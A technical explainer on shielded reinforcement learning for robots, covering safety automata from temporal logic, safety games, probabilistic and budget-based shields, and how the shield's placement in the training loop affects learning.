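# Shielded reinforcement learning on physical robots and in robot simulation

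## Shields and the robot control loop

In shielded reinforcement learning, a robot learns by trial and error while a second program, the shield, keeps it from breaking a safety rule. Before the learning starts, engineers compute the shield from the rule, written in a formal logic, and a simplified model of the robot and its surroundings. While the robot runs, the shield allows every action after which, according to the model, the robot can still follow the rule, and blocks the rest.

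Shielding comes from circuit design. *Shield Synthesis* (Bloem, Könighofer and colleagues, 2015) proposed attaching a small corrective component to hardware designs too complex to verify in full. The component had to ensure that the combined system always satisfied a few critical properties, while changing the design's output only when necessary and as little as possible. Older enforcement methods halted an offending program or buffered its actions until they proved safe. Neither works for a circuit that must produce an output at every time step, and neither would suit a drone in flight. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) then moved the component into the learning loop and computed it from a model of the environment as well as the safety rule, so that it could intervene well before a violation. *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Könighofer,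 Bloem and colleagues, 2025) also relates shields to the older field of supervisory control theory, in which a high-level controller disables some of a lower-level controller's actions.

### The learner and the rule

In reinforcement learning, an agent repeatedly observes its situation, picks an action, and receives a numerical reward. Its policy is the rule it learns for picking actions. The standard setting is the Markov decision process (MDP), which consists of a set of states, a set of actions, a function that gives the probability of each next state after each action, and a reward function. The agent looks for the policy with the highest expected return. The return is Σ γᵗ rₜ, where rₜ is the reward at step t and the discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, makes earlier rewards count more than later ones.

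The agent does not initially know the transition probabilities and must learn them by acting, so a physical robot learns where walls are by hitting them. Penalizing crashes does not solve this problem, because the robot must crash to receive the penalty. Könighofer and colleagues note that even an agent that acts on its best current knowledge is not guaranteed to always avoid unsafe actions.

A shield needs the rule in a form that a program can process, usually linear temporal logic (LTL). LTL starts from simple facts that are true or false in each state, such as "the robot is stopped", and joins them with "and", "or" and "not". It also has operators for time, including "always", written G, which requires that something holds now and at every later step, and "next", written X, which requires that it holds one step from now. Manganaris, Giammarino and colleagues (2026), in *Formal Methods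 in Robot Policy Learning and Verification*, give the example of an office robot that must never be in the conference room while the room is busy, a rule that needs only "always". Alshiekh and colleagues build up the formula G(r ∨ X g), which requires that at every step either r holds, or g holds one step later. If r means "the corridor is clear" and g means "the robot is stopped", then whenever the corridor is not clear, the robot must be stopped one step later.

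Both rules are safety specifications, meaning that every violation can be detected after finitely many steps and nothing afterwards can undo it. "The robot eventually reaches its charger" is not a safety specification, because no finite recording can show a violation when the robot might still reach it later.

Standard algorithms translate an LTL safety specification into a safety automaton, a finite-state machine that reads the robot's behaviour step by step and enters an error state when the specification is broken. The automaton for the rule about people has two other states, "free" and "must stop". From "free", it moves to "must stop" if a person is in view and stays put if the corridor is clear. From "must stop", it enters the error state if the robot is moving. If the robot is stopped, it returns to "free" if the corridor is clear and otherwise stays in "must stop". The states serve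 as memory, and Bloem and colleagues use a traffic light at a farm road to show why memory is needed. A lookup table can enforce "never green on both roads", but not "no switch of the green light from one road to the other without both lights red in between", because the second rule depends on what the lights showed before.

### A corridor worked by hand

Suppose a robot drives down a corridor towards a wall. There are d free cells ahead of it, and its speed v is 0, 1 or 2. At each step it changes v by at most one and then moves v cells, crashing if v is greater than d. The rule is G(no crash). Delivering quickly earns reward, which encourages the policy to drive fast.

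If the robot accelerates from d = 2 and speed 1, written (2, 1), it moves two cells and arrives at (0, 2), just touching the wall. It has not crashed yet, but it can brake only to speed 1, so its next move will take it at least one cell forward, into the wall. A monitor that checks for crashes only one step ahead would approve the acceleration, even though it leaves the robot with no safe action.

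To find every such trap, the designer treats the situation as a safety game between the robot, which picks actions, and the environment, which determines everything the robot does not control. The designer assumes that the environment behaves as badly for the robot as the abstraction allows. The abstraction is a finite, simplified description of how the robot and its surroundings can behave. It leaves out whatever does not affect safety, so the corridor model omits the parcel's weight and address. Each state of the game pairs a state of the safety automaton with a state of the abstraction. For a simple rule like "never crash", the automaton has only one state besides the error state, so the pairs (d, v) are enough.

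The solution works backwards from the crashes. In symbols:

D₀ = the crash states

Dᵢ₊₁ = Dᵢ together with every state in which, whatever the robot does, some move of the environment leads into Dᵢ

The computation stops when a round adds no new states. The remaining states form the winning region, from which the robot can stay safe whatever the modelled environment does. Könighofer and colleagues report that the running time is linear in the size of the game graph.

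In the corridor it takes two rounds. The first adds (0, 2), where both available speeds mean a crash. The second checks the two states that can lead to (0, 2), which are (2, 1) by accelerating and (2, 2) by holding speed. From (2, 1) the robot can instead hold its speed and reach (1, 1), or stop where it is, and from (2, 2) it can brake and reach (1, 1), so the second round adds nothing. The winning region contains every state at speed 0 or 1, because the robot can choose speed 0 and stay put for good. It also contains every state at speed 2 with d at least 1, since the robot needs one cell to brake.

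The shield permits an action exactly when the action keeps the robot inside the winning region. Moving at speed 2 requires at least three free cells, two to cross and one to spare. Moving at speed 1 requires one, and stopping requires none. The shield obtained from the game differs from the naive one-step monitor only at d = 2, where it forbids speed 2 and so prevents the robot from crashing in this corridor.

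A trap can begin several steps before the failure. Könighofer and colleagues give the example of a delivery drone flying near a building, where wind may turn a move north into a move north-east. They find dangerous cells up to three moves away from the wall. Alshiekh and colleagues use a 100-litre water tank whose valve must keep each setting for at least three seconds. Their shield does not let the valve open once the level is above 93 litres, because up to two litres a second may flow in before the valve can close again. Even for this small tank, the game has 602 states.

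The environment in the corridor example has been passive so far. If the floor is slippery, the robot may slide one cell further than intended whenever it moves. The state (1, 2) is then dangerous too, because the robot may still travel two cells after braking to speed 1. The shield therefore permits speed 2 only when at least five cells are free.

Requiring five free cells for speed 2 is very restrictive if the robot rarely slips. Instead of assuming the worst case, a probabilistic shield blocks actions whose modelled risk of a violation exceeds a threshold. Pranger and Könighofer (2026), in *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning*, define the risk of an action as the probability of a violation if the agent takes that action and then behaves as safely as it can. Suppose the robot slips on 5% of its moving steps. With four free cells, a move at speed 2 leads to a crash only if the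 robot slips twice in a row, a risk of 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.0025. With three free cells, the risk is 0.0975. A shield with a threshold of 0.01 therefore allows speed 2 with four free cells but not with three, while a threshold of 0.001 means the robot needs five again.

| Next speed | Dry floor | Slippery floor, worst case | Slippery floor, 5% slips, threshold 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | any distance | any distance | any distance |
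| 1 | at least 1 free cell | at least 2 | at least 2 |
| 2 | at least 3 | at least 5 | at least 4 |

Adding the rule about people to the dry-floor example removes every state at speed 2 from the winning region, even a hundred cells from the wall. A person may step into view at any moment, and the robot must then be standing still one step later, but from speed 2 it needs two steps to stop. Solving the game reveals this speed limit before the robot runs. A designer who finds the limit too slow has to change the rule, for instance to G(clear ∨ X X stopped), which allows two steps for stopping.

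### Before or after the choice

Alshiekh and colleagues describe two places for a shield in the learning loop. A pre-emptive shield comes before the policy and gives it a list of safe actions to choose from. At (2, 1) on the dry floor, the list is "stop, hold speed", and the policy picks whichever it rates higher. In software, the list is usually an action mask, a row of true-or-false values, one for each action. The learning algorithm must support masking, and some common algorithms have versions that do.

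A post-posed shield acts after the policy has chosen an action. At (2, 1) the policy outputs "accelerate", which would leave the winning region, so the shield sends "hold speed" or "stop" to the robot instead. If the policy had chosen "hold speed", the shield would have passed it on unchanged. An intervention is any instance of a shield removing or replacing an action that the policy would have taken.

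The designer chooses which action the shield substitutes for an unsafe one. The basic construction of Alshiekh and colleagues uses an arbitrary but fixed safe action. They also let the policy rank actions, in which case the shield takes the highest-ranked safe one. Pranger and Könighofer leave the choice to the user and suggest a braking action, the action with the lowest risk, or the safe action that the learner values most. A post-posed shield works with any learning algorithm, and even with a policy trained without a shield, though placing the shield after the policy can change what a learner learns during training.

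Neither position helps a robot that is already at (0, 2), perhaps because someone pushed it there. No safe action exists there, so the designer must provide a fallback in advance. Könighofer and colleagues mention braking, landing, or permitting only the least unsafe action as options.

### Inside the robot

A robot's policy often picks a high-level action, such as a heading, a target speed or the next waypoint, and a conventional controller turns it into motor commands. The policy picks actions at one rate, called the decision rate, and the robot updates its motor commands at another, called the control rate. A shield of the kind described here normally sits between the policy and the controller, where the possible actions are few enough to list and come slowly enough to check.

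The simulated car of Alshiekh and colleagues is a small example of this structure. The policy picks one of eight headings. At each step the car moves 3 pixels and turns by at most 7.5 degrees towards the heading it received, so a quarter turn takes twelve steps and 36 pixels of travel. The shield receives only which side of the car, if any, is less than 60 pixels from a wall, and it acts only on headings, with no direct access to the steering.

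As a rough example, suppose the corridor robot's cells are half a metre long and its policy decides twice a second, so that speed 2 means two metres per second. If the motor controller updates 200 times a second, it makes 100 adjustments between decisions, and the shield checks none of them. The abstraction assumes that the robot moves two cells per decision at speed 2, so the motor controller has to produce that movement. If it cannot do so exactly, the abstraction has to include the error, as it did for the slippery floor.

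A shield also needs a function that turns sensor readings into states of the abstraction. Pranger and Könighofer call this the translation function and leave it to the user to write. A mistake in it can defeat the shield. Suppose the robot measures 1.3 metres to the wall, which is 2.6 cells. A translation that rounds to the nearest cell reports three, so the shield permits speed 2. The robot covers two cells, has 0.6 of a cell left, brakes to speed 1 and hits the wall. Rounding down to two cells would have prevented the collision. The abstraction has to err on the side of caution everywhere, so that it covers everything the real robot might do, and the formal guarantee holds only to the extent that it does. The shield also depends on perception. It can keep the robot away from states marked "collision", but as Könighofer and colleagues point out, it cannot make a vision system classify an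 object correctly.

Solving the game or computing the risks happens once, offline. On the robot, the shield only has to translate the current observation and look up the permitted actions. Most of the human effort goes into writing the abstraction. Pranger and Könighofer cite this effort and poor software support as reasons why shielding has seen few applications in reinforcement learning despite its well-developed theory.

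### Other safety filters

Shields are a type of safety filter. *Safety filtering of robotic manipulation under environment uncertainty* (2025) describes safety filters as methods that monitor an autonomous system's planned actions at run time and modify them if needed. Control engineers have several of their own, which mostly work on continuous positions and velocities and on continuous commands such as a force or a steering angle. *A Decade of Learning-Based Control* (Schoellig, Müller and colleagues, 2026) compares three. All three start from the problem at (0, 2), that a state can satisfy every constraint now and still make a later violation unavoidable.

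Hamilton–Jacobi reachability is the nearest to the safety game. It starts from the states that violate a constraint and propagates backwards through the robot's equations of motion, and one version of it pits a safety-minded player against an adversary. The result approximates the largest possible safe set, at a cost that grows exponentially with the number of state variables. Control barrier functions avoid that computation. The engineer supplies a function b that is non-negative exactly on a chosen safe set, and the filter picks the command u closest to the desired one that satisfies

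b(next state) − b(current state) ≥ −α(b(current state)),

where the increasing function α limits how fast the robot may approach the edge of the set. Good barrier functions are hard to find for complicated dynamics, and the set they certify is usually smaller than the largest one. Predictive safety filters do not compute a large safe set at all. At each step they search for a backup trajectory that starts with the desired command, or one close to it, and ends in a small region already known to be safe. That moves the effort from the design stage to the moment of use.

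In the corridor, all three methods would permit the same actions as the shield. The function that equals d − 1 at speed 2 and d at the other speeds is a valid barrier, and with the loosest admissible choice, α(r) = r, its condition permits exactly the actions the shield permits. A predictive filter would reject the acceleration at (2, 1) because no backup trajectory starts at (0, 2). The shield differs from these methods in its automaton, whose memory handles rules about order and timing, and in its game, which depends on a finite list of states and actions. That finite list is also the shield's main weakness on a machine that moves through continuous space.

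The methods' names do not follow these distinctions. Model predictive shielding simulates a fixed backup policy forward and switches to it if the desired action would leave no safe continuation. It involves no automaton, and *Backup-Based Safety Filters* (2026) reviews it alongside a method based on barrier functions. In *Shielded Reinforcement Learning Under Dynamic Temporal Logic Constraints*, Yüksel, Buyukkocak and Aksaray (2026) start from temporal logic constraints but enforce them with a sequence of control barrier functions. From here on, "shield" on its own means one computed from an automaton and a finite model, and the other filters go by their full names.

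### What different kinds of evidence can show

A proof about a shield covers every run of the model and every policy, including policies that nobody has trained yet, but it doesn't show whether the model fits the robot.

Controlled learning experiments train the same algorithm on the same task with and without a shield. They can show whether the shield speeds up or slows down learning and how much it reduces reward. They are weaker evidence of safety than they seem, at least when the simulator and the shield come from the same model. Pranger and Könighofer offer a set of grid worlds that generate the shield's model automatically, so the environment and model match by construction. This is convenient for studying learning, but the absence of safety violations there mostly confirms that the software works.

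Robot simulators are a harder test for a shield because their physics engines include momentum, friction and positions between grid cells, which don't come from the shield's finite model. A safety violation in simulation can reveal a bad abstraction, but a lack of violations doesn't show how closely the simulator resembles the physical robot.

Only a demonstration on hardware tests the whole chain, including real sensors, delays and motors. The drawback is the small number of runs. If 20 independent runs produce no collisions, the true collision rate could still be as high as about 14% per run, at the 95% confidence level. A single collision, however, shows that some assumption failed.

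Timing measurements show only whether the shield's output arrives before the robot needs it, and they apply only to the computer and model size used in the measurement. Tests of transfer and adaptation check whether a shield computed for one set of conditions still works when the robot leaves the simulator, or when its floor, load or surroundings change. For example, such a test could run the corridor robot on a wet floor with a shield computed for a dry one.

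## What the proofs guarantee and what they assume

Alshiekh and colleagues prove that a shield built from a safety game enforces its rule, never leaves the robot without a permitted action, and blocks no more than it has to. They also argue that a learning algorithm still converges with such a shield in place. These results depend on different parts of the model, so a robot can meet the conditions for one but not another.

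### The product game

In the corridor example, distance and speed were enough to describe the game. The general construction uses two automata that read the same sequence of pairs (l, a), where a is the robot's action and l is a label containing the safety-relevant part of its state. An observer function f maps the full state to this label.

One of the two automata is the safety automaton, which has states Q and a subset F that excludes the error state. The other describes the abstraction. It has states Q_M and stays inside a subset F_M as long as the robot and its surroundings behave as the model allows. For example, it leaves F_M if the distance to the wall drops from ten cells to two in a single step, because no speed in the model can produce that drop. This automaton counts as an abstraction of the robot's MDP only if no run of the MDP makes it leave F_M.

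A state of the game is a pair from Q × Q_M. In each round the environment picks a label, the robot answers with an action, and both automata advance:

(q, m) → (δ(q, (l, a)), δ_M(m, (l, a)))

The robot wins if the play stays forever inside

(F × Q_M) ∪ (Q × (Q_M \ F_M)).

A state in the game is acceptable if the rule has not been broken or if the abstraction has already failed. Without the second condition, the environment would win every game, because it may pick any label, including "crashed" when the robot is ten cells from the wall.

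Solving the game gives the winning region W. In game state g, after label l, a pre-emptive shield permits the actions

λ(g, l) = { a : δ(g, l, a) ∈ W }.

### Safety and minimum interference

If the robot starts in W, the play never leaves W, because the shield permits only actions that keep it there. Every state in W is acceptable, so the safety automaton can reach its error state only after the abstraction automaton has left F_M, which cannot happen if the abstraction is right. This argument doesn't depend on rewards, probabilities or the learning algorithm, so it holds for every policy, but only when the policy runs with the shield. A learner may keep unsafe actions in its final policy even if it is penalized for every replaced action, and Alshiekh and colleagues conclude that the shield has to stay on after training.

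The shield cannot deadlock either. A state belongs to W only if, for every label the environment might produce, at least one action leads back into W, so the list of permitted actions is never empty. If the starting state lies outside W, no shield exists for that rule and model, and Könighofer and colleagues advise lowering the safety requirement where possible.

Minimum interference is harder to prove. Suppose the shield blocks an action. Alshiekh and colleagues construct a second MDP that agrees with the abstraction and everything observed so far, but gives equal probability to every successor the abstraction allows. The blocked action leads out of W, and from there the environment can force a violation. Because the rule is a safety specification, this takes finitely many steps. Every finite sequence of allowed moves has a positive probability in the second MDP, so permitting the action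 would create a risk of violation that no later choice could remove. Since the observations so far fit both MDPs, a shield that has to be safe in both must block the action.

On the slippery floor from the corridor example, the worst-case shield blocks speed 2 when there are four free cells, because two slips in a row would end in a crash. In the second MDP the robot slips half the time, so the crash has a probability of 1/4. Even if a real robot slipped only once a year, the shield would still block the action. It would also still count as minimally interfering, because it is compared only with shields that are safe in every environment the abstraction covers. If the abstraction is coarse, a minimally interfering shield can still interfere a lot.

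### Why learning can still converge

To prove convergence, Alshiekh and colleagues treat the shield as part of the environment. Pairing every state of the MDP with every state of the shield and deleting the blocked actions gives another MDP with fixed transition probabilities, so an algorithm that converges on MDPs in general also converges on this one. The proof doesn't establish how quickly the algorithm converges, and it doesn't cover algorithms that have no convergence proof without a shield, which include most of deep reinforcement learning.

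The learner may need to observe the shield's state for this to work. In the water tank, where the valve must keep each setting for three seconds, a learner that observes only "50 litres, valve open" cannot distinguish a valve that opened one second ago from one that opened ten seconds ago. The shield lets it close the valve only in the second case, so the same choice has different effects in what looks like the same state. Adding the shield's state to the observation removes the ambiguity. The learner does not need the shield's state if the rule restricts only the current label, as "never crash" does, and that label determines the state of the abstraction. The corridor robot meets both conditions if it observes its distance and speed.

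For a post-posed shield, Alshiekh and colleagues also require that replacement actions follow a probability distribution that does not change over time. The distribution may depend on the robot's state, the shield's state and the learner's ranking of actions. If the shield instead replaced "accelerate" with "hold speed" for the first thousand episodes and with "stop" after that, the outcome of choosing "accelerate" would depend on the episode number, but an MDP's transition function does not depend on time.

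Könighofer and colleagues repeat this condition, but they also list thresholds that adapt during training among the useful features of shields. The convergence argument doesn't apply while such a threshold is still changing. Safety doesn't depend on that argument. A post-posed shield with absolute guarantees protects even a policy that never observes the shield's state, and the replacement actions may change as often as the designer likes, provided each one leads back into W.

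### What the robot has to satisfy

The proofs mainly assume that the cautious abstraction already described includes every slip that can happen. If it omits one, the proof no longer holds. Including slips that never happen only reduces performance. The model must also be finite, with discrete time steps. Könighofer and colleagues cite several constructions for continuous spaces, but those need their own proofs.

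The proof holds only if the labels are correct at every step. It applies f to the true state, but a robot works from sensor readings, and the rounding error in the earlier corridor example was enough to cause a crash. Könighofer and colleagues note that the basic theory assumes the shield has access to the precise state. For robots that observe only part of the state, computing policies can be hard or even undecidable, though engineers can sometimes build a conservative shield that blocks some safe actions as well as unsafe ones.

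Because the automata have memory, the shield must also keep track of its own state. For example, a rule may require the robot to stop one step after a person comes into view. If the shield's program restarts while the automaton is in "must stop" and resumes in "free", the shield will let the robot keep driving, even though every sensor is working.

Finally, the proofs assume that the robot acts on the current label and that its action takes effect in the same round, as in the game. Suppose the corridor robot moves at speed 2 and its distance reading is one step old. The shield receives "three free cells" and permits speed 2, but the robot has already covered two of those cells, so it hits the wall. The shield can account for delayed observations or delayed motor responses only if the designer includes those delays in the game.

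### When the abstraction fails

Once a physical robot does something the abstraction rules out, the shield permits every action from then on. This happens because the abstraction automaton leaves F_M, and the winning condition then counts the game as won. Alshiekh and colleagues merge all such states into a single "paradise state". This state belongs to W, and every action from it leads back to it.

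Suppose a shield computed for a dry floor runs on a robot that slips once, ten cells from the wall, and moves three cells instead of the two predicted by the model. The robot still has seven free cells, which is plenty of room to stop. But the abstraction automaton has registered an impossible step, and this small modelling error puts the shield in the paradise state, where it no longer blocks any action. The policy can then drive the robot into the wall a few seconds later. The theorem still holds because it covers only behaviour that fits the model.

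An engineer can avoid this by changing the implementation. Entering the paradise state proves that the abstraction is wrong, so the program can brake when this happens. For a rule without memory, the program can also look up the current distance and speed at every step instead of relying on the automaton's history, which would have kept the shield working after the slip. Neither remedy restores the guarantee. If the robot slips with only three free cells, it ends up touching the wall at speed 2, and the program detects the error one step too late to prevent the crash. With coarse labels, the program may not detect a wrong abstraction until the robot crashes.

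### A limit per step does not limit the whole run

A probabilistic shield, as described earlier, judges an action by its risk if the agent behaves as safely as it can afterwards. Könighofer and colleagues count only violations within a finite horizon of h steps, because an event with a small probability at every step will almost certainly happen eventually. The horizon might be the length of the mission or the expected battery life. The minimal risk x in each state follows from the recursion

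x(s, h) = minₐ Σ P(s, a, s′) x(s′, h − 1),

where the sum runs over the next states s′. The value x is 1 at every violation, and with no steps left it is 0 everywhere else. The running time grows linearly with the number of states, actions and steps.

The shield checks one action at a time, and Könighofer and colleagues show the weakness of this with a chain of four decisions. At each one, action A is harmless and action B causes a violation with probability 0.1. The designer wants the total risk over the four steps to be at most 0.1. At every step the shield permits B, because the agent could choose A from then on. An agent that takes B every time ends up with a total risk of

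1 − 0.9⁴ ≈ 0.34.

The paper accepts the weaker guarantee because both alternatives have drawbacks. The shield could permit B only if the agent has not taken it before, but such rules tend to be hard to compute and penalize the agent for past risks that did no harm. The shield could instead forbid B altogether, but in other models this can leave the agent with no permitted action even though safe policies exist.

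The gap between the risk per decision and the total risk grows with the number of decisions. A robot that decides twice a second makes 1,200 decisions in ten minutes. If each decision carries an independent risk of 0.001, the total risk is about 0.70. Dividing the acceptable total by the number of decisions would restore a bound on the total risk, but a total of 0.01 allows less than 0.00001 per decision, which in practice is close to forbidding risk.

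A better threshold can't fix this completely. In *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs*, Heck, Macák and colleagues (2026) prove that for limits strictly between 0 and 1, no shield can both guarantee the limit for every policy and leave every safe policy unchanged. In their counterexample, a random event sends the agent into one of two states with equal probability, and each state offers a harmless action and one that is certain to cause a violation. The limit is 0.5, so a policy is safe unless it takes the harmful action in both states. When the agent proposes the harmful action in one state, whether the shield should block it depends on what the agent would have done in the other, which the shield can't observe. This problem doesn't arise at a limit of 0, so the classical shield can have both properties.

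Heck and colleagues try several compromises. Their "optimistic" shield keeps a running total of the extra risk the agent has taken. Each step adds the chosen action's risk minus the minimal risk in that state, weighted by the probability of the path so far. In the four-step chain, the first B brings the total to 0.1 and a second would bring it to 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.19, so the shield blocks it. The shield fails in the two-state counterexample because it permits the harmful action in both states. The "pessimistic" version assumes the worst about the branches it does not observe. It is always safe, but in their benchmarks it permitted hardly more than a classical shield.

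Another of their shields starts by permitting only the safest actions, then adds choices from the agent's logs one by one, keeping each only if the worst policy the shield then permits still respects the limit. In a drone-delivery grid world with a limit of 0.2, an agent that ignored safety had a violation probability of 0.24. A shield with a per-step threshold blocked practically nothing and left that probability unchanged. The classical shield reduced it to zero but permitted only 21% of the agent's choices, while the shield built from logs permitted 66% at a violation probability of 0.20. These figures come from a known model, so they show how restrictive the shields are but not how a real drone would fare.

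### Giving the learner a risk budget

Hamel-De le Court, Belardinelli and Goodall (2025), in *Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, bound the total by changing what the learner observes and chooses. They attach to each state a number q, the probability of a violation that the agent may still incur, which starts at the overall limit p. Along with an action a, the learner chooses a new budget α(s′) for each possible next state. In the simplest case, where the learner does not randomize between actions, the shield accepts the choice if

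Σ P(s, a, s′) α(s′) ≤ q and α(s′) ≥ β(s′),

where β(s′) is an upper bound on the minimal risk from s′. The average budget can't grow, and no state may receive less than it needs. Ordinary value iteration approaches the minimal risk from below and could produce budgets that are too small, so they compute β with a variant that gives an upper bound.

The safety theorem states that every memoryless policy in this enlarged MDP has a total violation probability of at most p. If each run stops at its first violation, every stopped run must have a budget of 1, because β is 1 at a violation. The average budget over all runs never exceeds p, so at most a fraction p of the runs can have stopped in a violation.

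In the four-step chain with a budget of 0.1, taking B once uses the whole budget. The violation has probability 0.1 and needs a budget of 1, which leaves zero for the other branch, so the agent must take A at the remaining steps. A budget of 0.19 allows the agent to take B twice. With a budget of 0.1, the agent may also randomize, for instance by taking B with a probability of about 0.26 at each of the four steps, which gives a total violation probability of 0.1.

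A second theorem shows that if β is exact, the best policy in the enlarged MDP is also the best among all policies that respect the limit. If β is only close, the reward is close too, provided some policy has a risk strictly below p. This is consistent with the impossibility result of Heck and colleagues because their shields receive only the path and the agent's choices along it. Here the learner must also divide its budget between the branches before the random event happens, which supplies the information their shields lack.

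Because the shield needs this extra information, a finished policy that outputs only actions cannot use it directly. The learner also has to handle larger state and action spaces, which Hamel-De le Court and colleagues warn may slow convergence. In their experiments on a media-streaming task, several grid worlds and a version of Pacman, the shielded learner stayed within the limit throughout training. It learned slightly more slowly than the unshielded one in most tasks, and much more slowly in the two where it had to find a safe way past lava. *ProSh* (2025) applies a similar budget to expected discounted cost without a known model, but its two conditions on the budget hold only approximately.

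A single budget can express only a single kind of failure, and it places no limit on how dangerous any one situation may become. Hamel-De le Court, Ohlmann and Belardinelli (2026), in *SC2*, extend the method to CPCTL, a logic that *Synthesis of Safety Specifications for Probabilistic Systems* (2025) introduced and that allows probability requirements inside one another. For a mobile robot, one could write

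P≥0.95 [ P≥0.99 [G ¬tipped] W_c docked ].

The inner part requires a probability of at least 0.99 that the robot never tips over. The operator W_c requires that bound to hold up to and including docking, or forever if the robot never docks. The outer part requires the whole condition to hold with probability at least 0.95. Joining such formulas with "and" sets separate limits for separate failures, such as collisions and an empty battery.

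The enlarged state contains a truth value for every subformula about states and a probability for every subformula about paths, so the example needs two probabilities instead of one budget. The shield checks that the truth values agree with the labels and the probabilities, that each probability is no higher than the next states can support, and that some policy can achieve the combination. It therefore rules out distributions over actions rather than single actions. According to the safety theorem, every policy that passes these checks satisfies the formula both during and after training. The drawback is that the designer needs a set of achievable combinations for each state, where the simpler method needed only the number β. CPCTL also leaves out much of ordinary probabilistic logic, including "or" between requirements on states.

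All these whole-run bounds need a more accurate model than the classical shield does. The classical proof needs a complete list of possible outcomes, while a probability bound also needs the probability of each one. If the corridor robot slips on 10% of its moving steps instead of the assumed 5%, the risk of moving at speed 2 with four free cells rises from 0.0025 to 0.01, and a budget computed from the old figure covers only a quarter of the actual risk. *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues, 2026) replaces the exact probabilities with ranges estimated from data, so the guarantee holds with high confidence instead of certainty.

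## Experiments on where the shield sits in the learning loop

The convergence proof of Alshiekh and colleagues covers both pre-emptive and post-posed shields, but it doesn't show which lets a robot learn faster, or whether either is faster than learning without a shield. Researchers have tested this in small simulated tasks. The results depend on the shield's position and on which action the learner credits with the reward when the shield replaces the learner's proposed action.

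### How a shield changes the training data

A reinforcement learning algorithm learns from records of a state, an action, a reward and the next state. Suppose the corridor robot is at (2, 1) on the dry floor, and its half-trained policy would accelerate with probability 0.8, hold speed with probability 0.15 and stop with probability 0.05. Accelerating leads into the trap at (0, 2), so the shield has to prevent it.

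Suppose a robot's policy accelerates with probability 0.8, holds its speed with probability 0.15 and stops with probability 0.05, and accelerating is unsafe. A pre-emptive shield uses an action mask to set the probability of accelerating to zero. The algorithm then divides the other two probabilities by their sum, 0.2, so the robot holds its speed with probability 0.75 and stops with probability 0.25. Holding is still three times as likely as stopping. A post-posed shield leaves the policy's probabilities unchanged and replaces "accelerate" with another action each time the policy selects it, so how often the robot holds or stops depends on the replacement rule.

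| Method | Hold speed | Stop |
|---|---|---|
| Mask | 0.75 | 0.25 |
| Replace with a random safe action | 0.55 | 0.45 |
| Replace with the most similar safe action | 0.95 | 0.05 |
| Always replace with "stop" | 0.15 | 0.85 |

Krasowski, Thumm and colleagues (2022), in *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning*, sort the methods into masking, replacement and projection, which chooses the safe action closest to the proposed one. They point out that projection makes the learner try actions at the edge of the safe set far more often than actions inside it. Random replacement adds exploration because it turns every unsafe proposal into a random safe action. Masking doesn't change how the learner explores.

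These differences matter most for on-policy algorithms such as proximal policy optimization (PPO), which assume that the current policy chose the recorded actions. If the shield always substitutes the most similar action and the records list what the robot did, 95% of the records contain "hold speed", although the policy would choose it only 15% of the time. PPO then misjudges how the policy's own choices affect the reward. Off-policy algorithms such as Q-learning can learn from actions that the current policy didn't choose, so they should tolerate the mismatch better.

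### Updating the values after one intervention

Q-learning stores a value Q(s, a) for each state and action, which estimates the return from taking action a in state s and acting as well as possible afterwards. After each step, it moves that value part of the way towards a new estimate:

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α [r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)]

Here α is the learning rate, and the maximum runs over the actions a′ in the next state s′. Suppose α = 0.5 and γ = 0.9, and at (2, 1) accelerating has a value of 8 and holding speed has a value of 6. The policy proposes accelerating, and a post-posed shield substitutes "hold speed". The robot earns a reward of 1 and reaches (1, 1), where the best action has a value of 10. The new estimate is 1 + 0.9 × 10 = 10, or 0 if the designer subtracts a penalty of 10 for the unsafe proposal.

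| What the learner updates | Value of "accelerate" | Value of "hold speed" |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 8 | 6 |
| The proposed action | 9 | 6 |
| The proposed action, with a penalty | 4 | 6 |
| The executed action | 8 | 8 |
| Both, without a penalty | 9 | 8 |
| Both, with a penalty for the proposed action | 4 | 8 |

If only the proposed action gets credit, "accelerate" is credited with the results of "hold speed", and its value climbs towards 10. This is harmless while the shield is running, but the policy keeps proposing an action that would crash the robot without the shield. The penalty fixes this after a single update, since 4 is less than 6.

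If the learner credits only the executed action, the value of accelerating never changes. If that value had started at 15, the policy would propose accelerating on almost every visit to (2, 1), no matter how often the shield intervened. The error would also spread to earlier states, because a robot that arrives from (3, 1) uses the highest value at (2, 1) to evaluate its last move, and that value would be 15 instead of 10.

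Masking avoids this problem. Krasowski and colleagues combine a mask with a deep Q-network, which estimates the values with a neural network. They exclude blocked actions both when choosing an action and when taking the maximum, so a wrong value for "accelerate" has no effect while the mask is in place.

Researchers disagree about how to update the learner when a post-posed shield replaces its action. Könighofer and colleagues recommend tying the reward to the executed action, because a naive shield breaks the link between an action and its consequences. Alshiekh and colleagues always update the executed action and also update the proposed one, with either a penalty or the same reward, so their learner makes at least two updates after every intervention.

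### The first grid worlds and the water tank

Alshiekh and colleagues tested these options when they introduced shielded learning. In a 9-by-9 grid, a robot had to visit several coloured regions in a fixed order. It was not allowed to hit a wall or to stay on any of four bombs for more than two consecutive steps, a limit that requires the safety automaton's memory. In a second, 15-by-9 grid, the robot had to visit two regions without crashing into a wall or another agent that circled the centre. The robot received a reward for completing the tour and a penalty for breaking a rule. It learned through Q-learning with a table of values and occasionally tried random moves.

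The shields in the reported results were post-posed. The learner proposed either one move or three ranked moves. When the shield intervened, the learner assigned its unsafe proposals either a penalty or the reward from the executed move.

In the 15-by-9 grid, only the learner that ranked three actions and received no penalty found the optimal path. Learners that proposed a single action or received penalties settled on worse ones. This is surprising, because neither difference changes which safe path is best. If the learner observes the other agent's position, a penalty for an unsafe move should not affect how the safe moves rank. The gap probably comes from how the learners explored in the time they had, but some of it could be chance, since Alshiekh and colleagues don't report how many runs they did.

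Penalties did less harm in the 9-by-9 grid, where a shielded learner that ranked three actions and received penalties reached the maximum reward. An unshielded learner also reached it, but more slowly. A learner that received a large penalty for unsafe actions instead of a shield never reached the maximum.

The shielded learners tended to learn faster in both grids. However, a learner that ranks three actions can make up to four updates after each step, while an unshielded learner makes only one. Some of the speedup may come from these extra updates rather than from avoiding crashes.

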